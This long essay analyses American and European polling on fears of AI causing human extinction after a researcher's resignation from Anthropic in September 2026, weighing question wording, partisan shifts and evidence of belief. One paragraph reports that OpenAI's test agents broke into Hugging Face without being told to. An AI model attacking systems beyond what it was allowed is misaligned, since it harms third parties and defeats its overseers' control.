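On 13 September, President Trump told reporters at his golf course in Ireland that "very negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). The next day he wrote on social media that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president, in a post reproduced in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference and put the call on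 speakerphone. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump said, as quoted in Financial Express' *Fear plays into China’s hands* (2026). He compared the idea of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects, according to The Indian Express' *A sick conspiracy* (2026). Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) described Trump as having made the debate about AI safety starkly personal.

That week the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon both spoke in favour of controlling AI at a conference in Washington. Senators and representatives voiced their worries at press conferences. On 16 September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, sent members home a day early to campaign for the midterm elections, as The Irish Times reported.

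### Why this warning and not an earlier one

People had been issuing similar warnings for years. Hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had come out in 2025. In March 2026 the Oscar-winning director Daniel Roher released a documentary about AI risk, and he later said he had expected it to have a bigger impact. In June Anthropic suggested slowing or suspending AI development. In July Altman said developers might have to slow down, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies petitioned the American government to help pace development.

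Coxon's thread had a greater effect than any of this. In the days afterwards, views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times. Soares's publisher told him he had sold more books that Wednesday than in a usual week. "The message never broke containment until now," Soares said. A pastor in Miami took questions about AI at a Bible study, and two parents at a school hockey game asked a New Jersey congressman what was going on.

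Coxon's warning was unusually credible. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* points out that it was a stronger signal than a resignation elsewhere, because the company he was leaving had a reputation for responsibility. Companies normally deny a former employee's accusation of recklessness, and readers must decide whom to believe. In this case, a senior colleague confirmed the claim about extinction, and the chief executive said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him.

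Insiders had resigned in protest before. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, left in 2024 and publicly complained that the company was neglecting safety. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) calculates that Coxon's thread, with 169 million views by 13 September, had 28 times as many as Leike's, which would give Leike about six million. Views on X are a loose measure, since one person can account for several, and Leike had not said that everyone might be dead by 2030. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the audience, and not only the messenger, had changed in two years.

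One change was that AI agents had done some of what the warnings described. In July, OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face, a target nobody had told them to attack. Coxon called such events "warning shots". Readers of extinction warnings no longer had to imagine an AI system acting against its makers' wishes, as they had in 2023. But the break-in had not caused national alarm by itself. When Engagious tested its scripts in August, most participants had not heard of the break-in.

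The timing also helped. The Journal describes a backlash that had been building for months over data centres, surveillance cameras and jobs. An election was eight weeks away, so politicians had a reason to respond quickly. About half of American adults had tried a chatbot, and many more than in 2023 could connect the warning to something they had used.

One event is not enough to determine how much each of these causes contributed, but comparing it with the earlier failures helps. In June and July, the public heard much the same message from some of the same executives, without a resignation, and paid little attention. In 2024, there was a resignation but no break-in. Coxon's thread combined the two. Luck probably also played a part, and Coxon said he had not expected the response.

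His success is more compatible with the message tests than it seems, because those experiments measured how people responded to a text a researcher showed them, not how many would pass it on. An employee saying that his employer may kill everyone, and that his boss agrees, is more newsworthy than the familiar worry about losing a job.

### What the pollsters asked

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, and Trump called the danger a hoax midway through the poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen per cent called the risk "almost certain", 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate. The total was 70 per cent among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60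 per cent among those who had voted for Trump, so most of his voters did not share his view.

Public First also asked people to choose between two policies. Forty-eight per cent agreed that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted development to continue because more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The other 22 per cent did not know, as The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports. The wording of the first option may have attracted people who were satisfied with today's chatbots as well as people who were frightened of AI.

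Support for stopping falls when people can choose something milder. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave respondents four options. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought that the United States needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China, and they also hoped for medical discoveries. Many of the 48 per cent who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option, so a campaigner who cites that figure as support for a worldwide halt is reading too much into it.

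Quinnipiac found the most concern, with 38 per cent of Americans very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent said people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent said AI agents acting on their own. The CBS survey found the same order. Hubinger worries mainly about a superintelligence that nobody knows how to align, so a large part of the public may agree with him that AI is dangerous but worry more about people misusing it.

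People outside the United States were also concerned. Later in September, Politico asked similar questions in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the results, says that more than half of adults in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain.

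### How much opinion moved

A Townhall column, *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), described the 63 per cent as a sea change in less than a year, but compared it with a December 2025 poll in which Americans were split over data centres, a different subject. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as separate, and someone can easily feel one without the other.

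Comparisons between more similar questions show less movement. In February 2026, 63 per cent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 per cent said it was developing too fast, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports. Pew had also recorded 16 per cent as not sure. Without them, its figure would be:

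63 ÷ (100 − 16) = 75 per cent

The AP-NORC answers left almost no room for people who were unsure, so this comparison gives no sign of a surge and might even hide a small fall. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March.

Many people were already uneasy about AI before 2026. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters in December 2025 preferred careful to rapid development.

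Opinion has shifted more clearly along political lines, with concern rising among liberals but not conservatives. In November 2023, YouGov asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). Eighteen per cent were very concerned and 25 per cent somewhat concerned. The combined share was 42 per cent among liberals and 45 per cent among conservatives. By September 2026, it was 61 per cent among liberals and 44 per cent among conservatives (YouGov, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*).

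This split began before Trump spoke. In June, a Pew survey found Democrats more concerned than Republicans about AI in daily life for the first time since Pew began asking in 2021. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) traces the change mostly to the ends of the political spectrum. Since 2023, concern had risen from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans. These changes nearly cancelled out, and overall concern was 52 per cent in both 2023 and 2026.

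The pattern also depends on the question. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported that, in a poll from the end of February, very conservative voters were the most worried that AI would eventually take control of humans, at 63 per cent. Seven months later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Some Republicans may have followed the president's lead in between. But "risks" can include job losses and pollution, which Democrats stress, while the idea of AI taking control may alarm people who distrust any distant authority.

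The polls up to early October therefore suggest that concern was still high a month after the resignation, but that much of it predated the resignation. The events of September seem to have changed what people were thinking and talking about more than what they would have told a pollster. Pollsters would need to repeat the same extinction question over the following months to show how far concern rose and whether the rise lasted.

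### What a "yes" is worth

Pollsters have found very different levels of belief by asking about roughly the same fear in different ways. One of these polls, a YouGov survey from March 2026, asked about technology in general and did not mention AI.

| What people said | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to make humanity extinct (Jain) | May–June 2026 | 27% of voters |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | March 2026 | 41% |
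| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | November 2023 | 43% |
| Extremely or very concerned that AI will take control of humans (Fox News) | February–March 2026 | 52% of voters |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Politico) | September 2026 | 63% |
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | September 2026 | 73% |

The dates explain some of the spread, but the wording probably explains more. To say whether extinction is "likely", people only have to judge its probability, but how "concerned" they are also depends on how bad it would be, as a commenter pointed out in the discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*. The nurse might put the chance of extinction at 1 in 200 and still be very concerned, because her whole family would die. Her brother might think extinction is more likely than not, but only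 in 300 years, and hardly be concerned.

"Moderate risk" is no more precise. Many people would use those words, or even "significant", for a 5 per cent chance of everyone dying, which was the median American estimate in the surveys by Coleman and his colleagues. Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that AI could destroy humanity "one day". That could mean centuries from now, and someone who expects extinction that late has no reason to change their pension plan.

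Agreeing with a poll statement also has no consequences for the respondent. Seventeen per cent of American adults is about 45 million people. If they were all almost certain that AI would destroy humanity within their lifetimes, many of them would probably be living very differently. Some probably chose the most dramatic answer to show that they dislike AI or distrust the people who sell it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

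A few questions did include a trade-off. Eighty-six per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, and majorities in several of Politico's six countries would let their own country fall behind to make AI safer. These questions test belief better than a question about concern does, although the trade-off is hypothetical and most respondents would not expect to give anything up themselves.

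### Rankings, chatbots and votes

If a belief guides people's behaviour, it should also affect which issues they prioritise. In the early summer poll that Jain reported, few of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI among their top two issues. He and his colleagues at The Argument, a magazine, warned that this could change fast if the danger became real. He compared it with the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Polls had shown that ending the right would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans.

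AI ranks higher on lists that name it. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears asked about AI for the first time in April 2026. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report, says harm from AI to politics came third, feared by 51.9 per cent, and harm to the economy came seventh. Corrupt officials came first and a new world war second. Neither of the AI fears in the top ten was about extinction. AI is also only one of several causes of extinction that people consider likely. When YouGov let people pick up to three in August 2025, 55 per cent picked nuclear war and 34 per cent climate change, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

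All these rankings are from before September, so they don't show how salient AI became afterwards. The AP-NORC poll offers a hint, with about eight in ten adults saying it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many saying the same about protecting workers. The Irish Times said swarms of AI agents were too abstract to frighten a public still struggling with food and fuel prices.

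People have also kept using chatbots. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse. In August, half of Americans and 48 per cent of daily users said they were worried about AI, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Continued use is weak evidence that people don't believe in the extinction risk, because one person giving up ChatGPT does not make a future superintelligence any less likely, and Coxon himself had said that current models could not cause extinction.

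Protests and donations are better evidence because they take time or money. After Coxon resigned, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, received several donations from individuals, including one of $40,000, which was unusual for a group funded mainly by grants. The Associated Press illustrated its October poll with a photograph of people holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a hearing on AI safety, and described them in the caption as a small group. A photograph is weaker evidence than a count, but neither the donations nor the protest looks like a mass movement.

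The midterm elections in November gave every voter an easy way to act. Pew noted in September that candidates in both parties had been debating data centres, regulation and jobs. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but that result alone does not show how many votes AI changed. During the campaign, a Townhall columnist thought that data centres could cost a Republican senator in Ohio his seat and hurt a Democrat running for the House in New York. The Indian Express reported that many voters did not want new data centres near them and worried about AI's effects on jobs and on children's education.

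In these accounts from mid-September, the AI issues that might win or lose votes mainly concerned voters' everyday lives. Extinction may have become more prominent later in the campaign. Even then, voters who feared it may not have had candidates who disagreed about it, or may have cared more about something else. The evidence is consistent with the public worrying about AI in general without voting on the basis of extinction, but it is too thin to prove that.

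### Believing without acting

People who can see no useful way to act may believe something completely and carry on as before. This is a good objection to using inaction as a sign of weak belief, as all of the evidence above does. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Then he brought up *The Terminator*, and said he had no idea where AI would end up and could do nothing to control it.

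Theusch is not being inconsistent, because he can't retrain Anthropic's models and writing to his senator might seem useless. During the Cold War, many people were convinced that a nuclear war might kill them, and they still paid their mortgages. The behaviour of AI researchers also shows that an ordinary daily routine is weak evidence of what someone believes. According to Coxon, many of his colleagues feared that the technology would kill everyone but kept building it because they thought that someone less careful would build it if they didn't.

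The reply works best for people who have no easy and effective option, and some people gained options in September. If Theusch began to think that a law could slow AI down, and a candidate in his district supported one, his vote would be better evidence of his beliefs than his silence is now. A pollster could learn more by asking people when they expect a catastrophe, what they think would prevent it and what they would give up to prevent it. Someone who answers all three in detail probably has a working expectation, while someone who has never considered them may still be sincere but is reporting a feeling about AI more than a forecast.

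### The charge of hype

In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it, while 26 per cent thought they were trying to make their products look more powerful or important. Marketing is a poor explanation of Coxon's behaviour. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees receive their shares only after six, so he got none, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He held shares from his previous job at OpenAI, but his thread attacked that company too.

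The executives' motives are harder to judge. Altman said he would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, which would be an expensive step to take just for publicity. Shares in AI companies fell around the world on the Monday after the calls for a slowdown. But Anthropic was still preparing to go public, and an established company can gain from rules that burden its smaller rivals. Townhall's columnist accused Musk of seeking that advantage.

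David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, suggested that the laboratories were instead motivated by fear of lawsuits over damage their products might cause. He told them to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. His point about permission is fair, and Amodei had partly accepted it by promising to let in independent evaluators whatever his rivals did. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't, which is why the executives also asked for common rules. The blogger paddo, by contrast, attacked Amodei for publishing a plan to keep building after agreeing with a man who had quit in alarm.

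Some of the administration's allies suggested that nonprofits concerned with AI risk had coordinated with Coxon to win favourable regulation. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, called the Democrats' sudden alarm an attempt to influence the midterms. Coxon said he had consulted people who had left AI companies for similar reasons, but that the decision was his own and nobody could have manufactured the response. Politicians surely did use the alarm, but that doesn't explain why Hubinger, who was not running for office, confirmed the claim about extinction within hours.

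Townhall's columnist also compared the alarm to the Salem witch trials and noted that majorities have often been wrong. He is right that a poll cannot show whether AI will destroy humanity, and Talking Points Memo, on the opposite side of politics, made the same point. But the threat in Salem was imaginary, whereas investigators have examined the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The Journal's description of extinction as a fringe opinion among industry experts also needs qualifying. Few experts predict that AI will kill everyone, but many think a catastrophe is possible, as the LEAP panel's forecasts showed.

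Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi had found little support for the older complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and in September some speakers raised the two together. In his speech at the Washington conference, Sanders discussed lost jobs, lonely teenagers, surveillance and threats to elections before turning to the loss of control. The House went home early without passing emergency legislation on any of these issues.
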